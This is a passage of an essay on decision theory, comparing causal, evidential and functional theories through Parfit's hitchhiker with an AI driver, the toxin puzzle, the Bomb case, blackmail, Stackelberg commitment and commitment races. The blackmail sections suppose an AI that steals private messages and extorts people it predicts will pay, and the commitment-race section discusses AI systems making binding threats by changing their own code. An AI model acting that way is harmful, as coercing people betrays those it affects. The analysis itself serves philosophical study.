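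There is some evidence that people react against predictions. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) showed people a real AI's forecast of their choice before they played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The AI, trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions, used basic demographic information to predict whether a person would give up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

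Participants who saw a forecast tended to give less, but the forecast had no significant overall effect on whether they left the predicted range. Only people who scored high on a test of reactance, the tendency to resist perceived threats to one's freedom, departed significantly from the range, and they gave less. Giving fell most among people who did not see a forecast because an earlier participant had decided to withhold it. Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 experiment in which people chose between card designs after hearing that a personality test had predicted their choices. The more accurate they were told the test was, the more often they chose against its prediction.

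Gorny and colleagues call a forecast that causes its own failure a "self-defying prophecy". Participants in Naito and Shirado's studies didn't see the forecast before choosing, so they had no specific prediction to defy, while the dictator game offered no prize for doing what the AI predicted. These differences may explain why believing in a prediction seems to make people comply with it in one setting and defy it in the other.

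The paper's explanation fits the single-choice studies better than risk-taking or outguessing does, but these results could be explained about equally well by participants suspecting that the AI could still change what was in the box. A more direct test would give different groups different accuracy figures, such as 55%, 75% and 95%, with the prizes unchanged. One-boxing should rise sharply once the figure passes two thirds if people reason as EDT recommends, whereas the figure should matter much less if they are simply deferring to an AI. The test would be more convincing if another team ran it, with a human predictor for comparison and a sealed forecast that participants could check afterwards.

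## A rescue that depends on a forecast of repayment

In most of the cases so far, people choose without knowing what the predictor has done, but in Parfit's hitchhiker they know it has already helped them. CDT and EDT both then advise against the repayment that the help depended on, so an accurate predictor will usually refuse to help anyone who follows either theory.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger. Parfit promises a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would not pay. The stranger can tell that he wouldn't, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

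The stakes are higher in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the hitchhiker is dying, the fare is $1,000, and staying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose the driver is an AI that controls a self-driving car. It takes people to the city only if it forecasts that they will pay on arrival, and it has no way to make them pay. Nobody else will hear what happened, and the hitchhiker cares only about money and survival. If the hitchhiker felt guilt or gratitude, or had a reputation to protect, they would have an ordinary reason to pay and there would be no puzzle.

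### Why followers of CDT and EDT do not get a lift

Once a follower of CDT has reached the city, the only effect of paying is to make them $1,000 poorer, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT also recommends keeping it, although it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the choice is evidence about what is in a closed box. Someone in the city already knows that they got a lift, and paying can't make this any more certain. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and not paying at $0.

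The hitchhiker can work all this out in the desert, and it would help them to decide now to pay later. But Parfit argues that a person who never does what is worse for them cannot make that decision. They know they would break the promise, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. An accurate AI will usually predict that they won't pay, and drive on.

A follower of FDT considers what would happen if their decision procedure had the output "pay" or "don't pay" for someone who has arrived in the city. If the AI has modelled that procedure, the output affects the forecast as well as the payment. With an accuracy of 99%, the expected losses are:

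- Paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Not paying: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

So a follower of FDT pays, even though they are already safe. But if the AI bases its forecast only on a trait such as nationality, FDT recommends keeping the money, just as it recommends taking both boxes from such a predictor.

### How accurate the forecast must be

Let F be the fare, L the loss from staying in the desert, and r the accuracy of the forecast. A person who would pay loses F with a probability of r and L with a probability of 1 − r. A person who would not pay loses L with a probability of r and otherwise loses nothing. It is better to be a payer when

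rF + (1 − r)L < rL

Collecting the terms in r gives L < r(2L − F), and therefore

r > L / (2L − F)

For a fare of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000,000, the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025. This is slightly lower than the 0.5005 needed in Newcomb's problem, because a payer hands over the fare only after getting a lift, while a one-boxer gives up the small prize even when the large one is missing.

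At 60% accuracy, which is roughly what the correlation for today's digital twins would imply, a payer has an expected loss of $400,600 and a non-payer one of $600,000. With a higher fare, the forecast would have to be more accurate for payers to have the lower expected loss. At a fare of $500,000, it would have to be right more than two thirds of the time.

An AI may also be better at recognising payers than non-payers. If it picks up payers with probability a and non-payers with probability b, being a payer is better when (a − b)L > aF. If the AI picks up nearly everybody, there is little reason to be a payer, even if the AI is right about 99% of payers.

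### Three ways to become a payer

A hitchhiker who wants the AI to expect payment could sign a binding contract, resolve to pay, or adopt a general policy of keeping promises.

The hitchhiker might use their phone to sign a contract to owe $3,000 if they don't pay the $1,000 on arrival. Paying is then the cheaper option in the city, so all three theories recommend it. Signing in the desert has a causal effect on the forecast, so CDT also recommends signing. If the contract turns a non-payer into a payer, their expected loss at 99% accuracy falls from $990,000 to $10,990, so a follower of CDT should be willing to spend up to $979,010 on it. The contract must be enforceable, and the AI must have information about it before making its forecast.

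Resolving to pay requires no lawyer or phone signal, but it doesn't change the payoffs, so the hitchhiker will still be $1,000 better off if they break their resolve. Meacham points out that people who always follow a decision theory can't use willpower to act against it, because they would then no longer be following it. So a resolve can rescue a follower of CDT only if they are able to stop following CDT for long enough to pay.

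A general policy of keeping promises covers emergencies that nobody foresaw, and it leaves a record that a predictor can study. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another person's way of deciding to judging them by their reputation. The disadvantage is that someone with this policy also keeps promises when nobody has made a forecast and they gain nothing by it. Parfit notes that it might be better still to seem trustworthy and break promises in secret. He sets this possibility aside by assuming that nobody can deceive anybody, and he thought cheap and accurate lie detectors could make that assumption more realistic. A good AI forecaster would have much the same effect.

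CDT supports adopting a policy of paying, but only for forecasts that adopting it can influence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT recommends that people abandon CDT for future problems but keep using it in problems already under way. Suppose that the AI fixed its list of people to rescue on January 1, and that the hitchhiker adopts a new policy on March 1. CDT recommends a policy of paying drivers whose forecasts depend on what the hitchhiker does from March onwards, but paying this driver nothing. If the AI foresaw that in January, it left the hitchhiker off the list. FDT recommends paying regardless of when the forecast was made, provided that it came from a model of the hitchhiker's reasoning.

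Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of rational choice is unlikely to be correct if, by its own standards, people should abandon it. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational people may be inconsistent over time in this way.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) examines whether someone can even resolve to do something they will have no reason to do when the time comes. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If they have the intention at midnight, they will receive the money by morning and are then free not to drink. The puzzle grew out of Kavka's work on nuclear deterrence, in which a government may benefit from intending to retaliate even if it would have no reason to do so after an attack.

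His reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking will only make the person ill.
2. So a rational person will not drink.
3. Someone who knows that they are rational can work this out tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what they know they will not do.
5. So a rational person cannot form the intention, and does not get the money.

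The philosopher David Gauthier rejects the second step. Suppose the million is worth 100 units and the illness costs 10. The most attractive result is to intend to drink and then not drink, which would be worth 100. Kavka thinks a rational person cannot form the intention, which leaves them with 0. Gauthier thinks they can, but that they must then keep their commitment. Their choice is therefore between 90 and 0, so it is rational to intend to drink and then to drink. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but concluded that the course of action it produced was irrational, which made the model useless to a rational player.

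Kavka's fourth premise is plausible for someone who is certain they will not drink. It is less clear for someone who is unsure, since many people sincerely intend to give up smoking while suspecting that they will fail. But this is little help to a person who has thought the matter through and knows that they always follow CDT.

The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the AI driver acts on a forecast of what the person will do. This makes the hitchhiker's position harder in one way, because a good forecaster would leave behind someone who sincerely intends to pay but would change their mind in the city. Someone who sincerely intends to drink and then changes their mind still keeps the million. The hitchhiker's position is also easier in one way, because a person who fully expects to cheat the driver would still get a lift if the AI could tell that they would pay on arrival.

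### Keeping to a plan that no longer pays

Gauthier had given a similar answer about agreements in *Morals by Agreement*. He contrasts straightforward maximizers, who do whatever is best for them at each moment, with constrained maximizers, who keep mutually beneficial agreements with people they expect to do the same. Because people can partly read one another's character, constrained maximizers have more opportunities to cooperate. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become one and to act like one when the time comes to keep an agreement. On this view, the hitchhiker should hand over the $1,000 because paying is part of a course of action that leaves them much better off than staying in the desert would have.

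A defender of CDT could reply that the hitchhiker was unlucky to have no contract to sign, and that this is not the theory's fault. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in the same way against other cases where it leads people to disaster. Meacham calls the idea behind their defence the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for people who cannot bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

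Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which people can bind themselves is a different problem, with more options. That the hitchhiker would have been fine with a contract is therefore irrelevant to the original problem. He accepts that a theory is not to blame for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but some theories can avoid this one. One of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they could. More exactly, it ranks complete strategies by their expected value according to the person's initial beliefs and desires, and recommends whatever the best strategy prescribes for the present situation.

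By those initial standards, paying on arrival is a better strategy than keeping the money, so a follower of this theory pays, without needing willpower or a plan made in advance. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, which can disagree when the forecast is very old. If a predictor made its forecast before the person was born, no commitment the person could have made would have influenced it, so the causal version would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

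### Two boxes with nothing hidden

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind and the other two theories do not, turns out to be the hitchhiker's problem in another form. Meacham credits a version of it to Gibbard and Harper, while Yudkowsky and Soares take theirs from Gary Drescher. The possible outcomes correspond exactly:

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
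|---|---|---|
| The predictor helps, and the person gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The predictor helps, and the person keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor does not help | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one on its left. At 99% accuracy, people who would leave the $1,000 if they saw a full box, but take it if they saw an empty one, can expect $990,010, and people who would always take both can expect $11,000. The difference and the accuracy threshold are again $979,010 and 0.50025.

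Yet many people think it rational to pay the driver and also rational to take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because death is what stands out in the first, while the money in the second box stands out in the other. The hitchhiker's choice also has a moral side, since keeping the fare means betraying someone who saved their life. This moral difference should shrink if the driver is an AI, though the car presumably has an owner who would lose the fare.

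The transparent boxes are also a problem for EDT. Its followers can expect $990,000 when they can't see inside the second box, but only $11,000 when they can, so they would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided that the predictor took the blindfold into account. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a theory of rational choice could lead people to pay to avoid true and relevant information. Followers of CDT would have no use for the blindfold, because they take both boxes either way.

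### A good disposition and a rational act

All three theories can agree that it is good to be the kind of person who pays, but this does not by itself show that paying is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it must also be rational to behave as though one had precommitted.

Parfit had already argued that an act can be irrational even when it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. He imagines that a robber threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what Parfit does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". He likewise thinks that it is rational for people to make themselves ignore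 all threats, but irrational for them to then ignore one that will certainly be carried out.

The drug case shows only that a disposition worth having doesn't always make the resulting acts rational. Yudkowsky and Soares could defend a narrower principle, that an act is rational if the person benefits from a predictor's expecting that very act. The AI gave the hitchhiker a lift because it predicted the payment, but nobody needed to predict each thing that Parfit did while drugged.

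In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill prefers to assess acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the right disposition is to pay the driver, and the right act on arrival is to keep the money. He sees no paradox, because the disposition to pay is rational and the act of paying is not. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that, under such a theory, people should become someone who disobeys it. Parfit answers this kind of objection by saying that the aim of a theory is to be true, not to be believed. This seems right, but it leaves the hitchhiker with the odd advice to hope that they will act irrationally when they reach the city.

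Schwarz suggests avoiding the conflict by changing what people care about. If breaking a promise would trouble someone more than losing $1,000, paying is the right choice under CDT, and an accurate AI will predict that they'll pay. He thinks evolution may have made people cooperative in this way, without giving them a different decision theory. One of his readers replied that this confuses a person's goals with their strategy for achieving them. Schwarz's suggestion also doesn't help a hitchhiker who cares only about money and survival, though few such people exist.

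### The Bomb case

MacAskill attacks FDT with a case that also tests the narrower principle. A person faces two open boxes and must take one. The Left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the person's choice, and put a bomb in Left only if it forecast that they would take Right. It made one mistake in every trillion trillion forecasts. It also wrote a note saying that it had forecast Right. The person is the last one in the universe, so no later predictor will learn what they did.

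FDT recommends taking Left. If the person's decision procedure had the output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and the person would save $100. MacAskill's argument against this is:

1. If someone is certain what each act will lead to, they should choose the act with the best result.
2. The person is certain that taking Left means burning to death and that taking Right means losing $100.
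3. So they should take Right.
4. FDT tells them to take Left.
5. So FDT is wrong.

A follower of FDT will reject the first premise, which MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. They already reject it when they pay the driver, because a hitchhiker in the city is also certain what paying will lead to, and the principle therefore forbids it. So the principle can't serve as a premise that both theories accept. Rejecting it has much worse consequences in the bomb case than in the hitchhiker case.

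Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, replies in a comment on MacAskill's essay that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that held before the person looked in the boxes. If a life is worth $1,000,000, a disposition to take Left has an expected cost of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, while a disposition to take Right costs $100. MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are a bad guide. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but prefers hummus after tasting both should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best strategy by the earlier probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich turns out to taste better, so his standard also recommends hummus. This answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't explain why someone who can see a bomb should still care about the strategy.

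Another reader points out that the story leaves out what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, their choice of Left has no bearing on what to do on seeing one, and FDT can recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rules out this possibility by specifying that the forecast was about what the person would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

The person might then wonder whether they are the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, that possibility can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing. Here, if the chooser is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, CDT still recommends Right, because taking Left would save the real person $100 in the first case but kill them in the second.

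FDT's advice to take Left also depends on near-certainty about the predictor. Suppose the predictor is perfect except for a probability m that someone would have put the bomb in Left whatever the forecast was. A disposition to take Left then costs m × $1,000,000, and a disposition to take Right costs $100, so FDT recommends Right as soon as m is above one in ten thousand. Anyone who found such a note in real life should have far more doubt than that. But MacAskill can stipulate that there is no such doubt, and a follower of FDT must then accept burning to death for a $100 saving that is no longer possible. This is a strong reason to think that an act can be irrational even when being predicted to do it is beneficial.

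### The Procreation case

Schwarz uses the example of a person deciding whether to have children to criticize a different feature of FDT. The theory recommends having children because the person seems to owe their own existence to a father who followed the same advice. Schwarz concludes that FDT makes this person miserable for no benefit, while someone in the same position who follows CDT has no children and a better life.

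Some of his readers question whether the father could have faced the same choice. If the father also had children to secure his own existence, the grandfather must have faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. The first ancestor had no such reason and would have chosen not to have children, so no later generation would exist. Schwarz replies that the story contains no contradiction, because the person only has reason to believe that their father was in the same position, and that belief may be false.

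A later reader objects to the comparison with CDT because the two people face different problems: the follower of CDT chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while the follower of FDT chooses between a miserable life and no life at all. But this is true only if we change the father's theory along with the child's. If two people each have a father who followed FDT, the one who follows CDT is happy and the one who follows FDT is miserable.

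In the hitchhiker's problem, the AI driver makes a forecast about one particular person, who would have stayed in the desert if they had been disposed not to pay. The father in Procreation makes no forecast about his child. He merely used the same theory as the child, and he would have made the same choice if the child had been disposed to choose differently.

FDT can avoid the problem if, as Schwarz suggests, people suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" instead of supposing that the theory itself gives a different answer. The hitchhiker would still pay, and the person in Procreation would be free not to have children. But this version would still recommend taking the box with the bomb, because the predictor's simulation depends on what kind of agent the person is.

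## Threats made only to people expected to give in

The hitchhiker is better off if the AI expects them to pay, but a blackmail victim is better off if the AI expects them to refuse. Suppose an AI has obtained someone's private messages and wants $1,000 to keep them secret. Publishing them would do that person $10,000 of harm. Before contacting anyone, the AI predicts whether they would pay, and it threatens only those it expects to. If someone it threatens refuses, it always publishes.

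Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish incriminating information unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. Publication would cost both of them $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program only after forecasting that the victim will pay.

### When a policy of refusing pays

Let c be the demand, D the harm if the blackmailer carries out the threat, and r the accuracy of the forecast. Someone with a policy of paying receives a threat with a probability of r and then loses c, so their expected loss is rc. Someone with a policy of refusing receives a threat only if the forecast is wrong, which has a probability of 1 − r, and then loses D. Refusing is better when

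(1 − r)D < rc

Adding rD to both sides gives D < r(D + c), and therefore

r > D / (D + c)

For a demand of $1,000 and harm of $10,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 11,000, or about 0.91.

| Accuracy | Expected loss for people who would pay | Expected loss for people who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600 | $4,000 |
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 91% | $910 | $900 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

Moderate accuracy is therefore bad for refusers. At 80%, they avoid the threat four times out of five, but the fifth time they lose ten times what they would have paid. A larger harm raises the accuracy needed to justify refusing, because people who pay never suffer it. If the harm is $1,000,000 and the demand is still $1,000, the blackmailer has to be right more than 99.9% of the time before refusing is the better policy. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a large prize makes even a mediocre predictor accurate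 enough to justify one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares use those larger figures, but assume that the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay. If it wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so refusing is slightly better. They say paying would be better at an error rate of 0.011%, but this must be a mistake for 0.11%, since a refuser would lose only $110 on average at the lower rate.

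The same condition limits what a blackmailer can demand from people who choose whichever policy costs them less. They will adopt a policy of paying only if the demand c is less than D(1 − r)/r, where D is the threatened harm and r is the accuracy of the prediction. If the harm is $10,000, that limit is $2,500 at 80% accuracy but only about $101 at 99%, so better forecasts would force the blackmailer to ask for less. Better forecasts don't help people who decide only after the threat arrives and will pay anything below $10,000.

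The threshold also falls if the blackmailer sometimes backs down. If it carries out only one threat in ten, the expected harm from refusing is $1,000, the same as the demand, and refusing is better at any accuracy above 50%. A blackmailer therefore has good reason to make sure its threats are carried out automatically.

### Before and after the threat arrives

Before the forecast, a follower of CDT may want to precommit to refusing, perhaps by giving someone else control of their money. If this lowers the probability of a threat from t to t′, the expected loss changes from tc to t′D, so precommitting is worthwhile when t′/t is less than c/D. In the example, precommitting has to cut the probability of a threat by more than nine tenths. If the blackmailer is 99% accurate and knows about the arrangement, precommitting would save $890 on average. The same reasoning applies to a follower of EDT,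 but a follower of FDT doesn't need to precommit.

After the threat arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $10,000. FDT recommends refusing if the forecast came from a model of the person's reasoning and was accurate enough. The person reasons that if their decision procedure produced "refuse", the blackmailer would probably not have threatened them. If the blackmailer had picked its victims by postcode, FDT would recommend paying.

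Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane". He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen to them again. They would probably not have received the threat if they were disposed to refuse, but this seems irrelevant to him, because they can't now choose not to have received it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

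The tiny demand makes the example look worse for FDT than it usually would be. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. A follower of FDT would almost never be confident that the error rate is so low, and so would pay the dollar. But Schwarz can stipulate that it is, and then the follower must accept ruin to save a dollar. This is hard to defend for the same reason as taking the box with the bomb.

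Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay lose less, though refusers may lose less over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. He accepts that the lifetime comparison matters to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. But, as with the hitchhiker, he would keep CDT and change what the agent cares about, here by giving it a vengeful streak. In the example, if giving in feels at least $9,000 worse to the agent than merely losing the money, CDT recommends refusing, and an accurate blackmailer will leave the agent alone. When the forecast is wrong, however, the agent suffers as much as any other refuser.

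### The letter about termites

Refusing also seems right in a case called XOR blackmail, but here EDT recommends paying, while the other two theories recommend refusing. The name comes from "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two things is true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced an early version about an AI that trades shares. The AI estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who has read its source code uses this risk to get money from it.

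In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a homeowner hears a rumour that their house has termites, which would cost them $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the homeowner would do on receiving a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

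The letter explains this rule. If the predictor is never wrong, the possible results are:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner would pay | Gets the letter and loses $1,000 | Gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 |
| Homeowner would refuse | Gets no letter and loses nothing | Gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 |

A follower of EDT who receives the letter reasons that they certainly have no termites if they pay and certainly do if they refuse. They value paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so they pay. A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't remove termites. A follower of FDT refuses because the output of their decision procedure affects whether they get the letter, but not whether they have termites.

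Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less, as a defender of EDT could point out, but only because the predictor doesn't write to payers who have termites. Suppose a tenth of all houses are infested, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse. Each group has 100 infested houses, but the payers also receive 900 letters and hand over $900,000. If the probability of termites is t, a policy of paying costs (1 − t) × $1,000 more on average than a policy of refusing. A follower of EDT can see this too before any letter arrives, and if t is 10%, would spend up to $900 to prevent themselves from paying.

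Eells's defence of EDT, that people can notice their inclinations before they act, does not help here. A homeowner who knows their inclinations perfectly can still take their choice as a sign of whether the house has termites, because the letter means that they will either pay and have no termites or refuse and have them. Requiring a stable choice, one that still looks best once the person is confident of making it, does not help either, because paying passes that test under EDT. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also concludes that neither defence works when the link between the choice and the good outcome is perfect.

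The problem remains when the predictor is imperfect. If a tenth of houses have termites and the predictor is 90% accurate, someone who has the letter should think termites have a probability of about 1.2% if they pay and 50% if they refuse. EDT still recommends paying, and would at any accuracy above about 50.1%. This seems to be a serious fault in EDT, because anyone who can predict its followers' choices and has access to news they care about can take their money without being able to harm them.

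CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, but they differ on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the homeowner gets the letter, refuses and finds termites. According to CDT, if they had paid, they would still have received the letter and had termites, so a predictor that is never wrong would have made a mistake. According to FDT, if they had been disposed to pay, the letter would not have come.

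### The advantage of moving first

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy before the other side, the follower, responds to it. Someone with a policy of refusing threats is in the leader's position if an AI can forecast that policy. The AI makes its threat before the person replies, but it has already taken the reply into account in deciding whether to threaten.

The AI's best response is to threaten someone who would pay and to leave alone someone who would refuse, because threatening a person who would refuse gains the AI nothing and may expose it. Both pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The person loses $1,000 in the equilibrium where they would pay and nothing in the one where they would refuse, and a leader can choose the better one.

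Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved a general result about leaders in games between two players. It allows for mixed strategies, in which a player commits to the probabilities of different acts instead of one definite act. Let l and h be the lowest and highest payoffs the leader could get in any Nash equilibrium without commitment. As *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains, the leader's possible payoffs with commitment form an interval from αL to αH, where

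l ≤ αL and h ≤ αH

The interval arises from ties, where the follower has more than one best response and the leader can't be sure which it will choose. Without such ties, the interval shrinks to a single payoff, and the leader does at least as well as in their best equilibrium. But moving first can hurt a leader who can commit only to a definite act, not to probabilities, as in a guessing game where the follower wins by matching the leader's choice.

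Sometimes commitment gives the leader more than any equilibrium would. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with the following game, where the leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower expects up and chooses left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to down, the follower chooses right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do still better by committing to up with a probability of 49% and down with 51%. The follower still prefers right, and the leader gets 2.49 on average. The limit is 2.5, at equal probabilities, but the follower is then indifferent, so the leader gets 2.5 only if the follower still chooses right. Conitzer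 and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best such mixture efficiently in any two-player game. For each response the follower could make, their method finds the leader's best mixture among those that make this response optimal for the follower. It then picks the mixture that gives the leader the most.

The same method can reduce the cost of deterring a blackmailer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat costs both the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000. Suppose the blackmailer knows the victim's exact probability of refusing, but not what the victim will do on a particular occasion. If the victim refuses one time in a thousand, a threat brings in $999 and costs $1,000 on average, so it isn't worth making. If such a victim received a threat by mistake, they would lose about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for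 someone who always refuses. This works only if the blackmailer knows the odds, responds to them, and is harmed by carrying out the threat.

### When both sides try to commit first

A blackmailer can become the leader by committing to threaten people whatever they would do. The person's best response is then to pay. Similarly, an AI that simply ignores people's policies can't be deterred by them. Suppose that a proportion g of blackmailers threaten everybody, while the rest forecast people's replies with 99% accuracy. With the original demand of $1,000 and harm of $10,000, refusing is better only if

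10,000g + 100(1 − g) < 1,000g + 990(1 − g)

which requires g to be below 9%. So even if most blackmailers are excellent forecasters, a small minority that threaten indiscriminately can make refusing the worse policy.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that two agents can both make commitments too soon if they care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how a situation arose. Such agents are "bullies" because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to visibly throw away their steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

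The side that commits "first" is the one whose commitment the other side learns about before making its own, even if it commits later in time. Someone who adopts a policy today can be the leader against an AI that made its plans last year, if those plans depended on an accurate forecast of the policy. An AI that commits tomorrow can also be the leader, if the person has already predicted its commitment and adapted to it.

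Commitments can also clash when each side means only to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punish unreasonable demands, but define "unreasonable" by different theories of fair bargaining. Suppose that B can get at most $100, which leaves $50 for A, and that each further dollar for A costs B two dollars. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives A $50 and B $100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received, which here is $66.67 each. If A insists on $66.67 and B treats any demand above $50 as bullying, they get into a damaging fight even though neither meant to exploit the other.

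One objection is that any system clever enough to make these commitments would foresee the disaster and make better ones. Kokotajlo replies that a system that thinks for longer risks letting the other side commit first, so it may commit before it is wise enough to choose well. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks this may not hold for AI, which could make a commitment binding and credible by changing its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He holds these claims tentatively and says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

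*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a blog post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made only the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. Refusing to look at the other side's commitments protects against threats, but it can't ensure that the two sides' commitments are compatible. A waiting period before commitments became binding would let both sides withdraw conflicting ones, though each would want the other to withdraw first.

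FDT does not settle whether the victim should pay, because its advice depends on why the blackmailer committed to threatening everyone. If the blackmailer did so because it predicted that people would pay, a follower of FDT has a reason to refuse, since a general policy of refusing would have made the commitment unattractive. If it would have committed regardless, the follower should pay. The threat looks the same in both cases, so the victim may be unable to tell which kind of blackmailer sent it.

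### Teaching a machine to expect refusal

A person may be able to influence an AI's forecasts if the AI learns from their choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the money from that round should accept any positive offer. But a proposer who cares only about money will offer half if they expect the responder to reject anything less.

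*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI changed how they played a game to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit themselves. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where the researchers work, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants.

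An earlier conference paper by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describes two experiments in which participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. In the first experiment, they told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), but the two did not differ detectably in how often they rejected fair ones.

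The second experiment separated self-interest from concern for others. In it, 127 people expected to face the AI themselves, 107 knew that only other people would face it, and 101 were in a control group. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each), with no detectable difference between the two. They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, apparently because they turned down more offers of $4.

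These refusals cost participants very little, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round counted, and less than a cent on average. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn. If it had learned only to maximise its own earnings, rejecting low offers would have taught it to offer more, but an AI that copied people's decisions as responders would have learned something else.

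It is also doubtful that participants were acting as Stackelberg leaders. Their behavior looks more like a habit than a strategy, because those who had trained an AI in the 2024 study kept rejecting unfair offers in a second session, even after the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train it. Kool has suggested that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

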